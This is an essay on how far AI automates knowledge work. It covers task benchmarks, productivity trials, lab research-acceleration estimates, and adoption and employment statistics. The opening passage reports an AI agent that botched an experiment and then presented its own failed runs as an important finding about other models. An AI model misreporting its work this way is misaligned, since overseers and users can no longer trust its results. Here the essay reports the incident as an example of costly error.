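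Some errors are still harmful because an agent can't undo them, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, or because it mistakes them for results. For example, Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. Astra gave those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

### The gap between a test and a job

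That experiment was part of a test on Epoch AI's own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. For example, when Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in the house style and given many examples, it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

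In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard.

In other tests, too, AI often gets a task mostly right without finishing it. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earns 77.4% of the points but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. A draft that is 77% right can save staff a lot of time, but a firm that wants to do without the staff can use only the tasks that pass.

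However, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers remove tasks from a test once AI can do them, AI will keep failing tasks on the test no matter how much of the organisation's work it takes over. The results are therefore good evidence that the remaining tasks are hard, but weaker evidence of how much of Epoch AI's work remains to be automated.

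The freelance index has a different bias. Each project comes with a brief and files that contain enough information to finish it. Real clients often provide less. A shop owner who asks for "something more modern" may find out what she wants only after rejecting two designs. The index also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to clients or colleagues, so Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an agent can work out what an incomplete request implies, but the agent can find much of the answer in the code.

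Even the longest projects are short compared with a job. A year of full-time work is around 1,800 hours, or more than 60 average projects from the index. An accountant gets to know her clients over that year, but an agent starts each test project with no memory of the others, so these tests can't show whether AI can learn continually.

The tests also leave out responsibility for mistakes. When an architect's plan is wrong, the client can demand a correction or sue, and the architect has a reputation to lose. A firm that uses an AI's plan has to find the errors itself or accept the risk. Judges needed only about 11 minutes to assess each freelance project, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version. A client who gives the job only to AI has no such version, so proper checking would take longer.

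These costs affect whether a client should use AI at all. A client who lets AI try first and hires a freelancer if it fails saves money on average only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than the AI's success rate times the freelancer's fee. At a success rate of 41.3%, that limit is $83 for a $200 project and $261 for a $633 project. An attempt that used the whole $150 allowed for Fable 5 would lose money on the smaller project but save money on the larger one if checking cost less than $111. This is one reason a model can pass many tests before it takes over much work, although this effect will weaken as prices fall.

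### How fast the remaining failures could go

The 2.5% score that Mazeika and colleagues reported in October 2025 had risen more than sixteenfold on the same test thirteen months later. Their conclusion that AI was far from able to do the varied work of remote freelancers was reasonable at the time, but the 2.5% is now outdated as evidence that automation is decades away.

The success rate can't grow sixteenfold again because it can't exceed 100%, so the odds of success are a better measure of progress. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took the odds from one success for every 39 failures to about 27 for every 39, a 27-fold improvement. Another 27-fold improvement would bring the success rate to about 95%. That would take until the end of 2027 at the same pace, or until early 2030 at a third of the pace.

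Progress could be slower than that. The projects still unsolved are presumably the hardest ones, and raising the budget from $30 to $150, with better tools and a second agent to check the work, gave a boost that may be hard to repeat. But AI may rarely fail at well-described projects by 2030, so the forecast that it will not have automated all knowledge work by then has to be based on the parts of jobs that these tests leave out.

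## Experiments and workplace measurements of how much AI speeds people up

In the tests of paid work, models worked alone, but many paying users have AI help with work they still do themselves. How much a firm will pay for that help depends on how much more its staff get done. The most reliable way to measure this gain is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks.

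### Trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites speed-ups of 56% and 21% from early trials on artificial tasks. The 56% speed-up comes from a trial in which programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

In a trial for METR, Becker and colleagues used real work instead. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the leading coding models of early 2025.

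Jobs took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking what came back. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so the AI often lacked knowledge that the programmers had. Becker and colleagues warned that someone starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well have worked faster with AI.

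The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant than the slowdown, since nobody would choose those models for this work today. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. The programmers had just spent dozens of hours on the work, and they were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%, which are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

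METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI doesn't help with six of them, but it cuts the other four to two hours each. Her total falls from 100 hours to 68, a speedup of almost 1.5x. If she keeps two of the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers see 80 hours fall to 64, a speedup of 1.25x. If she keeps out all four, they see no speedup.

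METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept having chance decide whether they could use AI on a task. Some programmers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and it is redesigning the study.

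Good evidence on how much AI speeds people up is hard to get. As AI becomes more useful, it is harder to find people who will work without it for an experiment, and the models tested are out of date by the time the trial ends.

### Trials in other occupations

Outside programming, the best studies found gains for most tasks, though they used even older models. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The newest and least skilled agents improved most, while the best became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The company didn't assign the assistant at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the sample is more than 300 times as large as the one in METR's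 first study.

Law students gained more in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) in which 127 of them did six legal tasks with and without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview raised their productivity by 34% to 140% on the tasks where it made a clear difference. But these were students doing set exercises, and an experienced lawyer with a familiar client might gain less, for the same reasons that METR's programmers did.

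In an older experiment with 758 management consultants, the effect of AI depended on the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave some of the consultants GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, this group worked about 25% faster than the consultants without it and produced better work. On a task the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, the group was 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

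None of these gains comes close to replacing the worker. With an uplift of 1.15x, a firm could handle the same number of calls with about 13% fewer support workers, but it would still need a person on every call. The AI assistant in the study only suggested replies, so we can't learn from it what happens when an AI agent of late 2026 handles the whole conversation.

### Eight times as much code

Staff at the AI labs use newer models than any published trial has tested, and they use them all day. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 2.5 times as much code a day into the company's shared programs in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

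Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think up experiments, read results and argue with colleagues. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it does mean. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

Y = C^β × O^(1 − β)

where C is the amount of code, O is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, output grows by M^β. Kwa takes β to be one half, roughly the middle of the answers he got from people he asked. The researcher's uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

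This model assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution that Jones and Tonetti also used, is 1. Kwa therefore tried other values:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code can't replace other work (the top row), researchers need only a limited amount of it and move their time to other tasks. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for the rest of their job. If code can replace other work (the bottom row), they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The rows agree this closely partly by luck, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when M is close to 7.4. With a fiftyfold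 increase in code, the uplift would depend much more on σ.

The table also suggests that bottlenecks inside a research job are milder than those Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. AI may speed up throwaway scripts far more than the delicate code that a training run depends on. When he allows for that, the uplift drops to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their jobs. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, real output has grown only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2x.

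Some of the code may hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Researchers may also write more code simply because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks 2.5x is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic. His estimate excludes any help AI gives with the other half of the job.

Nate Rush, who helped run METR's first trial, finds an individual uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6x. Rush's objection seems fair, because nobody outside Anthropic can check how wordy or useful the code is, and a modest change in either would bring the result below 2x.

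### From faster researchers to faster research

When a lab's researchers work faster, its models improve by a smaller factor, because the lab also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, that the overall speed-up in research equals the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, if computing power stays the same, a labour speed-up of 2.83x would speed up research by only 1.77x, and doubling the pace of research would require a labour speed-up of about 3.5x.

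METR has since tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing budgets and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that the models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

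These figures provide a rough check on Kwa's. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Working backwards through Greenblatt's formula gives a researcher's uplift of about 2.7x, close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. But METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.8x to 5x, and the exponent is one person's estimate, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

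The measurement also depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

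Anthropic had independently reached a similar number. In August it reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private version of the report put the central estimate only slightly below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

Even if all these estimates are right, we can't apply them to an ordinary office. Lab researchers have advantages that an insurance company's claims department lacks: they often get models before anyone else does, know the models' quirks, and work mostly in code, where AI is strongest.

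### What the labs' agents finish alone

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46% without anyone stepping in in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over those months. The Rundown AI points out that some of the improvement may come from people learning what to hand over. Because researchers selected the tasks, the 46% is a poor estimate of the share of all research tasks that AI could do, though a better one of what a sensible user gets out of an agent.

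Success also varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

That variation can decide whether delegating is worthwhile. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. She needs 15 minutes to explain it to an agent and 30 minutes to check the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the task herself from the beginning:

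| Agent's success rate | Her average time per task | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | none |
| 46% | 2.4 hours | 1.3x |
| 79% | 1.4 hours | 2.2x |

At a 25% success rate, the time she saves equals the time she spends explaining and checking. The table may be too pessimistic, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and a short correction can fix it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

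The agents have also replaced some human labour, though nobody seems to have lost a job over it. Fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several OpenAI teams set up to help with broken experiments. One team has stopped holding them and spends the time on other improvements.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of work that Claude led. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure, which is a good reason for caution.

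### What people say about their own speed

The highest figures come from asking people. Kwa cites an internal Anthropic survey from March 2026 in which the median respondent reported an uplift of 4x. The staff were using a model called Mythos. By Greenblatt's formula, a 4x uplift would more than double the pace of research, but Anthropic wrote in April that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that an outside party survey employees and managers instead, especially those who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means.

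Anthropic's earlier surveys were smaller still, with fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its small size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Between February and April, METR (2026) ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR distinguished speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person produces). The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the question's wording.

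One of METR's examples illustrates the gap. With AI, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard for her data far faster than she could by hand, but the dashboard isn't important to her project, and she would never have built it without AI.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers judged themselves in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were presumably more likely to reply.

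METR (2026) estimated time savings without asking workers to report them. It gave a model 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code and had it estimate how long an engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures cover only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI, so they don't measure how much AI speeds up work overall.

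People may answer more thoughtfully when asked about trade-offs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how many of their colleagues they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the uplift is about 1.7x, though the trade was hypothetical.

### An engineer's salary and her AI bill

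Spending a lot on AI can make sense for a firm even if the larger estimates are wrong. Suppose an engineer costs her employer $300,000 a year, her work is worth at least that much, and her AI use costs $50,000 a year. An uplift of 1.5x produces extra work worth $150,000, three times the cost of the AI. Even 1.2x, roughly what METR measured among its returning programmers, produces $60,000 and covers the cost. An uplift of 1.04x produces only $12,000, which is less than the AI costs.

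In general, the spending pays for itself if

U − 1 > B / W

where U is the uplift in value, B is the AI bill and W is what the worker costs. The calculation assumes that extra work is worth as much as the work she did before. If the firm had already given her the most valuable projects, it needs a somewhat higher uplift.

About 2.6 million engineers with bills like hers would account for all of the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in the autumn, even if they all kept their jobs.

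OpenAI's own researchers use far more. Their median use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, roughly four times the mid-August figure. That comes to about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. To justify that bill, the $300,000 engineer would need an uplift of more than 2.8x, but a researcher who costs $1 million would need only 1.55x. OpenAI also pays only its own computing costs, which are presumably lower than list prices. The heaviest use, at up to $23,000 a day, is harder to justify this way unless those researchers are supervising agents that do the work of a whole team.

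The same uplift can also justify dismissals. Suppose a firm has three of these engineers, an uplift of 1.5x, and no use for extra work. Two engineers with AI can then do all the work for $700,000, compared with $900,000 for three without it. But as in the tax-return example, the lab earns more when nobody loses a job. It gets $150,000 from a firm that keeps all three engineers and $100,000 from a firm that keeps two, unless those two use more AI to cover for their colleague.

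## Adoption, employment and productivity statistics

National statistics should eventually show whether employers are keeping the third engineer or dismissing her. So far the statistics show fast adoption of AI, fewer openings for young people in office jobs, and no widespread job losses.

### How many firms use AI

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks the monthly share of its American business customers that pay for AI. It first reported 56.1% for August 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reported 56.8% for October, but its monthly gains imply that Ramp has since revised August down to about 55%. That revision is as large as October's entire increase, so a single month's change means little. The slowdown over a longer period is more reliable. The share nearly doubled between the start of 2025 and March 2026, when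 it reached 50.4% (Ramp, *Business Spending Report Spring 2026*, 2026), but rose only about six points in the next seven months.

Official surveys give much lower figures. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed cites a government working paper that puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter.

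Much of the difference comes from which firms each source covers. Ramp's customers have chosen to buy financial software, and they are probably keener on new technology than the average business. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, which includes businesses such as plumbers and cafés. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) obscures this difference by republishing Ramp's series as the share of "all businesses".

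The Census figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. If nine cafés with five staff each don't use AI and an insurer with 45 staff does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but half of the workers are employed by a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. People report more use than their employers do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, so some staff presumably use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

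The sources also measure different things. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts a firm that pays for a subscription nobody uses and misses one whose staff use free tools. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so part of the increase since then comes from the new question. The consulting firm McKinsey reports the highest figure, nearly nine in ten, from a survey in which over a third of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

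The employment-weighted figure is probably the most useful of these for Patel's forecast, because it comes closest to showing how much work takes place where AI is used. None of these figures measures how much of that work AI does.

### What they spend

Most firms that pay for AI spend very little on it. Ramp's median customer spent $16.32 per employee in October, less than the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription. The top 10% spent $801, and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. That top 1%, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, accounts for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses in Ramp's data.

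Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, which supports the earlier inference that software makes up far more of the labs' revenue than of the world's knowledge work. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This is the clearest sign in these data that AI spending is spreading to another occupation, though Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper models.

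Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price Ramp customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in late summer. At the lower price, customers would have to use 1.7 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Some companies had set cheaper models as the default for all staff, and the share of tokens going to the most capable models fell from a peak of 53% to 45%. Prices fell another 21% in about a month in the autumn, while total AI spending rose 1.65% in October. If both figures cover roughly the same weeks, token use grew by more than a quarter.

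However, firms still want the best models. Those models' share of spending rose slightly in October, to 69.5%, and *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that business users send three times as many requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier.

Ramp's figures also differ sharply from those from the labs. In October, spending by Ramp's customers on Anthropic's tokens grew 0.5%, while Anthropic's revenue run rate grew 14%. Ramp's data omit foreign customers and many of the largest companies, and may not include AI that firms buy through a cloud provider. The data are therefore a poor guide to the labs' total revenue, though they are a good source on ordinary American businesses.

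### Tasks handed over and tasks shared

Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with its Claude models by how the user and Claude divide the work. It calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops or checks the work with Claude, or tries to learn something.

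In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through its API, which connects Claude to other software, as automated, compared with about half of conversations on its chat site. The chat figure has barely changed since. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, augmentation made up 52% of chat conversations in November and 53% in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that automation in the API fell sharply over those months, which is surprising because the use of coding agents grew rapidly in the same period. The fall may partly reflect how Anthropic counts tasks, since Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small API calls and Anthropic labels each as a separate task.

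The June edition of the index compares how people get the same output from different products. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in chat and a single human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and finds it 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating the same tasks more fully. Anthropic also found that people stay more involved when the work is valuable. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations have 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third.

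OpenAI's data also show people delegating bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

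Automating a conversation falls far short of automating a job, because a person can still start the conversation and use the result. If agents ran around the clock, usage should be spread fairly evenly over the week, with about 14% on Sundays. Ramp's *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data are good evidence against software factories that run all weekend, but weaker evidence about supervision, because an agent that answers suppliers' emails unsupervised would also be busiest from Monday to Friday, when suppliers write.

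### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could do their tasks, and divides them into five groups.

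Between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The young exposed workers therefore ended up with

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with their peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%.

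The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, and held steady or grew in those where people mostly use it to assist them.

Critics soon offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to climb in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that were similarly sensitive to interest rates, and they did the same for remote work and education. Their estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

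| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from earlier decades and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

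The gap is also much smaller in official data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the country as a whole.

If AI were the main cause, one would also expect the gap to have widened faster as AI improved, but its growth has slowed. The gap grew by nearly half a percentage point a month over its first 32 months, reaching 15% by July 2025. Over the next 11 months it grew by a little over a third of a point a month, although the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at least tripled and coding agents became reliable. Firms may have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve, but a cause that has acted steadily since 2022 fits the figures at least as well.

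One possible explanation is a general hiring slump. Workers age out of the 22-to-25 group within four years, so its numbers depend on steady hiring. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring slump reduces the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs sooner. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. They describe their results as facts about employment and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

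### Evidence from other countries and from firms

The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This comparison rules out causes that affect all young workers equally, but not a slump confined to office work.

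Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, where AI can hardly be responsible. This suggests that a weak job market explains much of the fall in exposed jobs too.

Danish records allow a more direct test, because they show what happened to people whose employers promoted AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on earnings and hours. It compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. Both groups faced the same interest rates and national economy. The study ruled out average effects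 larger than 1% on earnings or hours. But its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, too little to expect firms to cut many jobs. The study is therefore strong evidence about the chatbots of those years, but it provides almost no evidence about agents.

*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) describes a study that matched Ramp's spending data with workforce records for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including entry-level jobs. AI may not have caused the hiring, since a company with fast-growing sales can afford both new software and new staff. Adopters may also have taken business from rivals who then hired fewer people, in which case a study of individual firms would find gains even if total employment fell.

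Interviews support the idea that AI affects hiring before it affects existing staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior positions also make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's own technical hiring. In August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention has become a bottleneck.

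### Output per hour and labour's share of income

GDP includes spending on a data centre while it is being built, before anyone uses it. If a company spends $1 billion on one, including $600 million on imported chips, the project adds $1 billion to investment, subtracts $600 million for imports, and raises GDP by $400 million. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in AI.

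The use of AI raises GDP more slowly than it raises AI companies' revenue. When a law firm pays for AI, the lab's sales and the firm's costs rise by the same amount, and these cancel out in GDP unless the firm sells more legal advice or frees staff to produce something else. If the firm passes the savings on to clients, the gain appears in the statistics only if statisticians detect that the same fees now buy more advice, which is hard to measure in a service. Staff also spend time learning the tools and reorganising their work, which counts as hours worked even though it produces nothing that clients buy.

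The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that productivity, measured as output per hour in nonfarm businesses, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

Labour's share of US income has fallen. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services. This year is on course to be the first in which the share is below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with AI would lower labour's share, but so would large profits at chipmakers and cloud companies, even if AI replaced nobody. The share had also been declining for decades before ChatGPT, so the new low is weak evidence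 that AI is replacing workers.

### How large an effect to expect

The two labs' revenue is large for an industry but small relative to the whole economy. If worldwide AI spending is $100 billion to $200 billion a year and half of it comes from the United States, whose economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, American spending is about 0.2% to 0.3% of output.

The effect of this spending on productivity depends on the uplift. At 1.5x, the engineer with a $50,000 AI bill produces a net gain of $2 for every dollar spent on AI. At that rate, American AI spending would raise output by $100 billion to $200 billion, or 0.3% to 0.7%. At 1.2x, the net gain is only 20 cents per dollar, and output rises by less than 0.1%. Most of the labs' revenue was added in the past year, so nearly all of the gain would be part of that year's 2.1% productivity growth. Even a gain of 0.3% to 0.7% would be hard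 to detect, because productivity growth often varies by that much for other reasons.

The effect on employment depends on p, the price of AI work relative to the wage. If all the American spending replaced workers who each cost $100,000 a year, the number of jobs lost would be:

| Price relative to the wage (p) | $50 billion of American spending | $100 billion of American spending |
|---|---|---|
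| 1 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 0.1 | 5 million | 10 million |

The United States has about 160 million jobs. Losses in the top two rows come to at most 1.3% of them, which ordinary job growth could easily hide. The bottom row is much harder to reconcile with employment data. Losing 5 to 10 million jobs, nearly all of them in offices, should have reduced employment in the most exposed occupations, but in ADP's sample it grew. So either firms pay much more than a tenth of the wage when AI replaces someone, or most of their AI spending doesn't replace anyone. The employment data therefore put a rough upper limit on substitution, which revenue alone could not do, but not on the work AI does in addition to what people already did.

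The effect should be easiest to see in software. If American businesses supply half of the roughly $90 billion that the two labs earn from businesses, and engineering teams account for 72% of that half, those teams spend about $32 billion a year on AI. That figure is probably too high, since some engineering teams buy tokens for products they sell to others. The country has roughly two million software developers and testers, who earn perhaps $260 billion in total, so their employers would be spending about an eighth as much on AI as on their pay. If all of that AI spending replaced developers at half their wage, a quarter of their jobs would disappear, which would be obvious in employment statistics.

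### Little substitution, or substitution that starts with hiring

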